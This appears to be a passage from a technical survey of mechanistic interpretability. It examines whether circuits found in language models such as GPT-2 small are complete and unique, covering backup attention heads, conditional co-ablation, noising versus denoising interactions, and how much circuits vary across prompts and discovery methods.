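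A smaller "naive" circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's margin, while the full circuit was 0.46 away. But when whole groups of heads were removed from both the model and the naive circuit, the model kept a much higher margin, which showed that the naive circuit was incomplete. Under the greedy search, the naive and full circuits did about equally badly.

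Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, test a single removal that the analyst chooses in advance. They call the removed components the primary set, $S$. The response of a circuit is the margin it loses, and its incompleteness is the difference between its response and the model's:

$$r(C) = F(C) - F(C \setminus S) \qquad\qquad D(C) = |r(M) - r(C)|$$

This criterion is easier to compute than Wang and colleagues', but weaker. A circuit with $D = 0$ can still respond wrongly to every other removal. Its margin can also be wrong by the same amount before and after the removal, because the subtraction cancels the error.

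### A backup that leaves no trace in the intact model

Suppose a primary component writes 1 towards the right answer, and a backup writes 1 minus whatever the primary writes. The output is their sum.

| Removed | Primary writes | Backup writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Primary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either of the two components leaves the model's output at 1, but removing both destroys the behaviour. A circuit that contains only the primary component also outputs 1, so it is perfectly faithful. When the primary is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's output falls to 0 while the model's stays at 1, so the difference between them is $D = |0 - 1| = 1$.

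If we add an idle component that always writes 0 into the same sum, we can't tell it from the backup in the intact model by examining each component separately. Both write 0, and removing either has no effect. Their gradients are also the same, since a small addition to either one's output would raise the sum by the same amount. They differ only when the primary is absent, because removing the backup then lowers the sum by 1, while removing the idle component still has no effect.

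The interaction between two components is the loss from removing both minus the losses from removing each alone. For the primary and the backup it is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$, and for the primary and the idle component it is 0.

Gong and colleagues use a similar construction to prove the general point that a model can contain a backup and an irrelevant component with the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. No score computed from those three quantities can separate the two. The proof shows that such a model is possible, but not whether real backups are ever this hard to distinguish from irrelevant components. It also covers only measurements of one component at a time on the intact model. A researcher could instead look for components that tend to be active together, or read the weights, which would show the toy backup's dependence on the primary component.

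### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, CoAx, measures how much a component's importance grows once the primary set is gone. On IOI, the primary set consists of the three name movers, and the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small are the candidates. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on 96 prompts and record the logits of all words at the position of the answer.
2. Zero one candidate head, run the model again, and record how the logits change. Repeat for every candidate.
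3. Zero all three name movers together and record the new logits, which serve as the reference for the next step.
4. With the name movers still missing, zero each candidate in turn and record the change from the new reference.
5. Convert every change into a single size, subtract each candidate's size in step 2 from its size in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

If removing a candidate changes the logit of word $i$ by $v_i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to that word, the size of the change is

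$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts. Likely words count for more, and a shift that moves every logit equally counts for nothing. For example, take two words with probability 0.5 each. If a removal lowers one logit by 1, the size is 0.25. If it lowers both by 1, the size is 0, because the probabilities stay the same. The formula doesn't mention "Mary" or "John", so the method needs no right answer. It does need the analyst to say which components to remove first.

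The subtraction in step 5 discounts heads that were important all along. A head with a large effect both before and after the removal scores about zero, like a head that never matters.

Gong and colleagues also prove that the before-and-after change in a candidate's effect is a sum of its interactions with the primary components. With one primary, the sum is exactly the interaction from the toy example. With three, it has seven terms: three interactions between the candidate and one primary, three between the candidate and two primaries, and one between the candidate and all three. CoAx measures the sum directly, without working out the terms. The result is an identity that holds for any model, so it can't establish that a high-scoring head is a backup. Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel. On IOI the higher-order terms add little, since a version that sums only the pairwise interactions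 does nearly as well. That version needs twice as many runs of the model.

On GPT-2 small, the whole procedure takes 283 runs over the prompts in addition to the initial one. With 48 prompts, Gong and colleagues measured a running time of about six seconds on that model and six minutes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

### Recovering the IOI backups

On Gong and colleagues' prompts, removing the three name movers lowers the margin by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing only the eight documented backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of those two drops.

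The heads' direct contributions change much more than the margin does. The name movers' contribution falls from 2.52 to zero, while that of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the remaining 133 heads rises from −0.77 to +0.39, a slightly larger increase than the backups'. About half of the compensation among attention heads therefore comes from outside the documented backup group.

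To see whether CoAx finds the backups, Gong and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would have an AUC of 0.5 on average.

| Ranking of the heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
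| CoAx: growth of that effect | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the model before and after the removal. When Gong and colleagues took the same difference for the gradient score, its AUC reached 0.938. Despite CoAx's high AUC, its top eight heads included only four of the eight documented backups, and its top twenty included six.

The ranking depends on which heads the analyst removes. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those closest to the name movers in damage caused, size of the change in the output, and depth in the network. The 16 closest sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, worse than guessing. Starting from only one of the three name movers still gave 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the AUC to 0.74. Omitting a few heads from the primary set therefore lowers the AUC less than including wrong ones. LayerNorm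 rescaling doesn't explain the result, because the AUC rose to 0.983 when the normalisation was held at its intact values.

The comparison with 0.665 overstates CoAx's advantage, because that figure is only the best among gradient and single-ablation scores, and other measurements of the intact model do far better. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gives 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name gives 0.96, although this requires knowing what a name mover does. A researcher could therefore have found most of the real backups without removing anything, unlike the silent backups in the proof.

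The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to and copy names but contribute little to the answer. This set contained five heads, three of them documented backups. CoAx reached 0.983 on it, compared with 0.955 for the activity score and 0.444 for single ablation.

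### Whether the additions complete the circuit

The circuit has to include heads with the right labels and also respond to the removal as the model does. Gong and colleagues started from the circuit without backups, added eight heads chosen by each method, and measured $D$ for the removal of the name movers.

| Circuit | Incompleteness $D$ |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |
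| With the documented backups | 0.30 |
| With CoAx's top eight | 0.24 |
| With the eight largest effects after the removal | 0.18 |

The heads CoAx selects halve the gap, and the circuit does slightly better with them than with the documented backups. The simpler score in the last row, which skips the subtraction, narrows the gap further, but only one of its eight heads is a documented backup. $D$ compares two average losses, so a circuit can match the model's loss with heads that play some other role. Faithfulness has the same weakness, since a circuit can also score well on it with the wrong components.

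Gong and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They removed the name movers together with each method's eight heads, then compared the margin with its value when they removed the documented backups instead of those eight. The average difference was 0.99 for CoAx, 1.71 for the simpler score and 1.24 for random heads. CoAx's difference is more than a third of the intact margin and not much smaller than the one for random heads, though they describe it as a close match. CoAx had a clearer lead over both alternatives when they compared the full distribution of output probabilities.

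A third experiment tested directly for compensation. After removing the name movers, the researchers froze the selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. Freezing the documented backups reduced the margin by 0.57, compared with 0.90 for CoAx's heads and 0.27 for random heads, with wide variation among the random sets. CoAx's heads therefore carry out part of the compensation. Other heads also contribute, since freezing the eight heads favoured by the gradient score, none of them a documented backup, reduced the margin by 1.36.

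### Other mechanisms and other models

Outside this circuit, nobody has a list of documented backups to check against. Gong and colleagues instead measured repair directly by freezing one head at a time after a removal and recording the extra damage. They tested four primary sets in GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads), using three kinds of prompt for each.

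CoAx's ranking correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. It was 0.204 for the name movers and 0.030 for the duplicate token heads. Most heads repair almost nothing, and their order is probably close to random, which lowers the correlation even when the few important heads rank high. Even so, an auditor couldn't use a score that agrees this weakly with measured repair to estimate how much a particular head would compensate.

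Eight models from other families, with up to 8 billion parameters, were tested on continuing a repeated random sequence. The primary set was the four strongest induction heads, and each method then chose ten more heads to remove. Removing CoAx's ten heads did more damage than removing ten random heads in every model, 6.7 times as much on average. Qwen2.5 had a ratio of 22, and the average without it is 3.55.

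A gradient score computed on the intact model did just as well, with an average of 6.86. This weakens the case that conditioning on the removal is necessary, but the test isn't well suited to settling that question, because any method that finds important heads scores well, whether those heads were important from the start or became so after the removal. The results show that CoAx can select influential heads in larger models, but not whether those heads are backups.

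Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models choose between a living and a non-living noun, as in "The bridge was inspected by the" (engineer) and "The bridge was flooded by the" (storm). When they removed the circuit and searched again, they found no strong, compact replacement in any of the models. Such a search could miss redundancy spread thinly over many components, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every circuit has a backup.

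### AND, OR and ADDER gates

CoAx requires the analyst to know the primary set already. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, try to find redundant paths without that knowledge, by classifying how the inputs to a component combine:

- In an *AND* gate, the component needs all its inputs, so removing one does about as much damage as removing several.
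- In an *OR* gate, one input is enough, so the damage comes only when the last one is gone.
- In an *ADDER* gate, each input contributes its own share, and the damage grows with every removal.

The smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate. Since researchers usually want small circuits, a search for faithfulness tends to discard the other OR-gate edges, which completeness requires.

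Noising a clean run finds AND edges but misses OR edges, and denoising a corrupted run does the opposite, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case. Chen and colleagues use both methods and classify an edge as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

Chen and colleagues applied this to three existing discovery methods on GPT-2 small, with IOI among the tasks. At equal numbers of edges, the combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising alone. Removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage, which they take as the sign of completeness. Wang and colleagues instead compare the circuit and the model under the same removal. Chen and colleagues chose a different measure because sampling too few sets $K$ can make that criterion unreliable.

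The gates they recovered on IOI make some sense given the known circuit. OR gates mostly receive edges from heads with the same function, and AND gates from heads with different functions. But sorting edges by gate type depends on the two searches keeping similar numbers of edges. If one keeps many more, ADDER edges appear in only one of the two lists and get the wrong label. The scheme also can't represent other relationships, such as XOR, where a component responds to either input but not to both.

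A more basic limit of the combined method is that it cannot detect dormant backups, which become active only when another path fails. It can find two paths that work in parallel, since the inputs to an OR gate of this kind are all active in the clean run. The toy backup writes 0 in the clean run, so denoising would copy that 0 into the corrupted run and change nothing. Noising would miss the backup as well.

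### Interaction effects in patching

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain the disagreement between noising and denoising with causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the routes it takes. Both procedures are supposed to measure the effect that passes through one component. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information around that component, and later layers combine the two. The component's measured effect then depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. The interaction is the difference between the two results:

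$$\text{INT} = \underbrace{(Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}})}_{\text{noising effect}} - \underbrace{(Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}})}_{\text{denoising effect}}$$

Here $Y$ is the margin in each of the four runs. Restoring the clean output of name mover 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the margin by 2.58, more than for any other head. Corrupting its output in a clean run lowers the margin by only 0.29, which ranks it twelfth among the heads. The interaction is −2.28, nearly as large in magnitude as the denoising effect.

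Neither procedure gives the right ranking for every purpose. Noising moves the four backup heads that most resemble name movers from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–128. Denoising places only one of the nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads in the top 26, because their signals help only when other heads are active too. Noising places all nine in the top 26.

The size of the interaction depends on both the experiment and the model. It is small when the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly alike, and zero when the later layers just add the component's output to the rest. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of heads on IOI had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. Of 129 transformers compiled from written programs, 99 had essentially no interactions. Discovery methods are often tested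 on such models, so a method can do well on them without having to handle interactions.

Groups of components also interact, which explains how corrupting the IOI circuit can do more damage than corrupting every head in the model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the circuit's 26 heads in GPT-2 small, the margin fell by 4.75, but when they corrupted all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowers the margin by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already corrupted. Those heads push the damaged model towards the wrong name, so measuring their effect in the intact model would give the wrong sign for the damaged one.

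Their group experiments also divide the backup name movers into two kinds. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 resemble name movers, but have about the same effect whether or not the name movers work. The effects of other heads change when the name movers stop working. Corrupting head 10.2 lowers the margin by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 without the name movers. The effects of heads 10.6 and 11.9 grow by smaller amounts, and head 11.2 goes from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

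Some of CoAx's apparent misses on the documented backups may be errors in the labels. CoAx measures growth in a head's effect, so it is unlikely to rank a head highly if that effect stays the same. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Gong and colleagues zeroed the heads and measured the whole output distribution, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used corrupted prompts and measured the margin.

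Combining noising with denoising also fails to reveal the role of head 10.2. Its own interaction score is only −0.07, so the two procedures give nearly the same low estimate of its importance. Researchers can see its role only if they remove the name movers first.

### Recruitment or a coupling that was already there

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that become active when the name movers fail. Ahmad and colleagues would instead expect a gradual response from components that depend on the core in the intact model. In an experiment relevant to this disagreement, Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' output in steps and measured the backups at each step.

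| Share of name movers' output removed | Margin | Size of backups' output (intact = 1) | Average loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.04 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.08 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 1.11 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 1.15 | 0.104 |

Both measures of the backups rise almost linearly with damage, without the jump we would expect if the backups all switched on at the same level. Averaging could again hide backups that switch on at different levels, but the data can be explained without them. The backups also have some effect before any damage, and this effect roughly doubles as damage increases. This looks more like a dependence that was present all along than one that begins with the damage.

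A large interaction isn't evidence of a switch either. The toy backup outputs 1 minus the primary's output, so its output rises linearly as the primary weakens and is 0.5 when the primary is at half strength. It still has an interaction of 1 with the primary and no effect in the intact model. Recruitment in Gong and colleagues' sense, growth in importance after a removal, can therefore occur with a fixed linear coupling.

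Standing opposition is a stronger claim, because it requires a component to work against the right answer in the intact model. Head 11.2 does this. The eight documented backups as a group do not, since their direct contribution to the margin was already +0.57 before the removal. The other 133 heads fit the claim better, because their contribution went from negative to positive. They include the negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. A single removal thus seems to reduce existing opposition in some heads and increase existing support in others.

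Head 10.6 hardly responded to Ahmad and colleagues' doses, which only exchanged one name for the other. But when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, its direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, as one would expect if the head responds only to whether a name has arrived, not to which name it is. A developer who plans to delete or edit a component therefore has to test for backups by making that same change.

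## Uniqueness and stability: whether other prompts and methods give the same circuit

Tests of faithfulness and completeness compare one circuit with the model, so they don't show whether a second auditor working on the same model would find the same circuit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this as a common gap in the field, where researchers find a circuit whose output matches a behaviour and then describe it as *the* circuit that causes it.

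Two auditors studying the same task could find different circuits for three reasons. Several circuits may fit the same data equally well. The result may change with a new sample of prompts or a different method. Or the auditors may have used different kinds of prompt, and a circuit that works on one kind may fail on the other.

### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR (either input but not both). They ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data.

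They then looked for the logical steps that the neurons in each circuit might carry out. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and accept either. The neurons' activations fitted an average of 536 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

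They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They counted a placement as perfect if intervening on those neurons always changed the output as the algorithm implied. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the size of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates, so models that perform many tasks may have fewer alternative interpretations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not extend to language models, but think that anyone who believes it disappears in larger models should show why.

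The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a perfect circuit didn't have to be minimal, and adding an idle connection to one produces another. But according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits remain even after selecting for both faithfulness and minimality. In one of its examples, a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations, so no selection rule that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

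One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it helps people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and give a similar example from physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics assume different basic quantities but make identical predictions. The reply is good when the rival explanations agree about the case at hand. It is weaker for an auditor who wants to edit a component, because two circuits can match on every tested prompt and still place the behaviour in different parts of the network.

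### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2 small

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for a second one after finding the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for the IOI task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used gradient descent to find a small set of edges that performs the task when every other edge is set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt.

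The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either one, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46, an index of 0.02. Across 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

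Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish these circuits from backups, which become active only when another circuit fails. They say the alternatives are all active in the intact model. Their own figures make this doubtful. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, no better than guessing. An independent second circuit should have kept working. Either it needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or other parts of the model interfere with it when they are active.

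The smallest circuit they found has only three edges, which run from the input through the first MLP layer to head 10.7 and on to the output, yet it gets 86.7% of prompts right. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of names in the intact model. Only the head's value input is connected, so where it attends can't depend on the text. It probably attends about equally to all names and suppresses "John" twice as much as "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. If so, the circuit solves the task by a shortcut that has little to do with how GPT-2 small normally solves it.

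Chen, Jin and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning with two different objectives. The least similar pair of IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when the circuits only had to do the task, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. Part of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from requiring only the right answer, but circuits found with the stricter objective can still differ greatly.

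Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative circuits within a small group of neurons. The test questions need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and gave them the values they have on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This often changed the model's preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba". A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

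Across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the whole group reversed the preference in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, but the pattern makes sense because a small change can reverse a near-tie. The margin therefore affects how much a changed answer reveals about the particular neurons removed.

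### New samples of the same prompts

Even if only one circuit were correct, researchers would have to estimate it from a limited number of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the estimate varies. They first computed the exact effect of patching each edge of GPT-2 small on each IOI prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. When they approximated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

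Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about a tenth of the mean, which is precise enough to tell a strong edge from a weak one. But a discovery method also needs a cutoff, and small errors determine which of the many edges near it are included in the circuit.

To see the effect on whole circuits, the researchers ran EAP-IG on three tasks (IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than) in GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama. They changed the data in three ways:

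| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Share of prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap: redraw prompts from the same dataset, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, redrawing the same prompts changed the circuit more than replacing them did. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them repeated, so it acts like a smaller dataset. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which is discouraging for using these methods on larger models.

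Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely reporting the overlap between bootstrapped circuits. They note that the Jaccard index weights all edges equally, so a circuit could have a stable core of important edges even if its weaker edges vary from one bootstrap sample to the next.

### Other methods

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the discovery method's settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama, one greater-than circuit came from summing each edge's scores and replacing activations with their averages. Another came from taking the median score and replacing activations with those from corrupted prompts. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about a fifth of prompts but shared only 3 of 35 edges.

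Other results in the same experiment show that circuits can be stable but inaccurate. On subject–verb agreement, seven different settings produced fairly similar circuits, each with a Jaccard index of at least 0.53 against a representative circuit. Yet all of these circuits gave different outputs from the model on about three quarters of prompts, so auditors could agree on one of them and still have a bad description of the model.

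The circuit a method finds can depend on arbitrary choices, such as the numbering of the heads in each layer, which ACDC follows when it goes through them. When Chen, Jin and colleagues shuffled that order on IOI, the circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined how much such differences would change what an auditor writes down. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic, and Mahale imagined two analysts using circuits to do this. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on IOI in GPT-2 small, varying the discovery objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, measure, size threshold, prompt variant and random seed. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour lies and how many components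 it involves.

Fewer than half of the combinations (7,561) produced a circuit that met the threshold. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour is located in many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28%) was that it is located in a few components, mainly in late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. Using the same evaluation measure throughout, the most influential setting, lowered this only to 59%.

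Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. The Jaccard index of a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't exceed 0.001 even if the larger contains the smaller, so the median overlap of 4% that Mahale reports is hard to interpret. It is more informative to compare circuits of equal size, using statements that mention only the layers. These statements still disagreed 27% of the time, against 38% for random circuits. The methods therefore find something real about the location, but a second analyst would contradict the first in more than one case in four. Mahale tested one task in one small model, and a replication on a second model was still to come.

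### Other kinds of prompt

Méloux and colleagues' paraphrases changed the task little. Rai and colleagues made larger changes, creating 32 variants of four tasks. They varied complexity (two or three people in an IOI sentence), syntax (active or passive) and domain (names or single letters). They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, keeping 5% of the model's edges, and tested each circuit on the other variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

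| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Entity binding means keeping track of what belongs with what. In this task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. An auditor who tested only the first position would have missed this drop.

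When only one circuit transfers, the model may use the simpler variant's mechanism plus something extra for the other variant, or it may use different mechanisms that partly overlap. The seven pairs where neither circuit transfers are better evidence for different mechanisms. Comparing edges would not have reliably identified these pairs, because their median Jaccard index was 0.45, close to the 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

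The order of the names can matter too. Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated their IOI search without the three edges of their smallest circuit. They found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on prompts that mixed both name orders ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary", with John repeated), but they found sparse circuits that worked when they searched each order separately.

A circuit can score high on faithfulness whether it covers one mechanism or several. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding prompts in equal parts and ran EAP-IG on the mixture in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. But the circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the specialised circuits did on their own tasks. Nearly all of its edges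 came from one or both of the specialised circuits. An auditor could easily mistake this combination for a single general mechanism.

Wide transfer can also mislead. In another of Yavuz's experiments, zeroing 12 neurons lowered a small Qwen model's margin by 27% on questions about capital cities and by 24% on new questions, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from a question about a different country also had almost no effect, because the values hardly vary between questions. The neurons transfer to every question because they supply something like a constant, and they show no sign of carrying information about any particular capital.

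### Different edges, same computation

A model may still be doing the same thing when two circuits have different edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task, in which a model sees A B C D and later A B C, and has to continue with D. They kept the task the same and varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models.

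The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found in only one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands did not break the computation either. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between the circuits' structure and their function "phantom specialization". Because circuits also differed between repeated runs on the same band, the researchers suggest that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs more or less arbitrarily.

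A failure to find specialisation is convincing only if the method could have detected it. The method was therefore tested on small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the method detected the difference. On the copying task itself, it could usually have detected an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It could not have detected specialisation among features inside a component or at particular token positions.

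Bayat Makou and colleagues' result conflicts less with Rai and colleagues' findings than the papers' titles suggest. Both groups judge circuits by running them on other prompts. Sequence completion is also a copying task, and all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs for that task transferred in both directions. Their failures came from entity binding, IOI and addition, which Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test, and from changes to prompt structure, which affect the task more than a switch to rarer words does. Bayat Makou and colleagues did repeat part of their study on subject–verb agreement and got similar results.

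It is less clear whether different methods also yield interchangeable circuits. Mahale used Cohen's kappa to check whether the IOI circuits got the same prompts right. Kappa is 0 when two circuits agree no more often than their accuracies alone would imply, and here it was 0.015. Many of the circuits could barely do the task, and the smallest chose the right name only about half the time. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate. These made their mistakes on different prompts, so an auditor who wants to trace a mistake can't treat them as equivalent.

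### Stability as a property of the model

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) treats a change in the circuit as information about the model, rather than as evidence against the circuit or the method. A model that has learned one procedure for addition should use it for any number of digits, but a model that has learned a separate procedure for each length will fail at some length because its capacity is finite.

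Sun avoids having to decide which edges are in the circuit. In a "soft circuit", every edge $e$ has a score, the average change in a performance measure $L$ when the edge is ablated:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ the model without the edge, and $y$ the right answer to $x$. Sun compares two soft circuits by the rank correlation $K$ of their scores. One can divide a task into subtasks in several ways, for example by number of digits or by whether the sum requires carrying. The model is $\varepsilon$-stable if the average correlation between subtasks exceeds $\varepsilon$ under every division considered:

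$$\inf_{\mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim \mathcal{S}}\big[K(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon$$

Sun applied this to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each, treating each of the 64 combinations of lengths as a subtask. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families. These included one for sums of equally long numbers, and separate ones for sums where the first number was longer and sums where the second was longer. Since $a + b = b + a$, a model with a general procedure should treat the last two kinds of sum alike. Gemma was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

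The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, so all the subtasks have something in common, and near 1 every subtask is its own family. Estimation noise also lowers the correlations, as we would expect from Méloux and colleagues' results, but noise wouldn't sort the subtasks so neatly by length. The link with accuracy is a correlation, which Sun describes as indicating a potential causal connection. For an auditor, a sharp change in the circuit between two kinds of prompt may be a sign that the model's performance changes too.

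### From groups of prompts to single queries

If one task can involve several mechanisms, researchers can look for a separate circuit for each. Rai and colleagues propose scoring every edge on every prompt, clustering prompts with similar scores, and running an ordinary discovery method on each cluster. For the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants, and in four of the seven the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Circuits from random groups of prompts separated the variants to some extent in two of the seven. On the other pairs, clustering did not consistently do better than chance. Researchers also still have to work out what the prompts in each cluster have in common.

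Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, go as far as possible in this direction and look for a circuit for one prompt. They needed a different measure of faithfulness, because the usual ratio is unstable on single prompts, as Miller and colleagues had found on IOI. Their measure is

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

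For multiple-choice questions, $L$ is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the others. If the model scores 0.5 on a question and 0.1 on its corrupted version, circuits that score 0.4 and 0.6 both have an NDF of 0.75, because overshooting the model's score lowers the NDF as much as falling short by the same amount.

Existing methods did poorly on single prompts. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG recovered about 65% of the model's IOI performance when it averaged scores over the dataset, but less than 50% on individual queries, where there is no averaging to cancel the noise in the scores. Wu and Barez noticed that a paraphrase's circuit sometimes worked better on the original question than the question's own circuit. They therefore had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases, built a circuit from each of the ten versions, and kept the circuit with the highest NDF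 on the original question.

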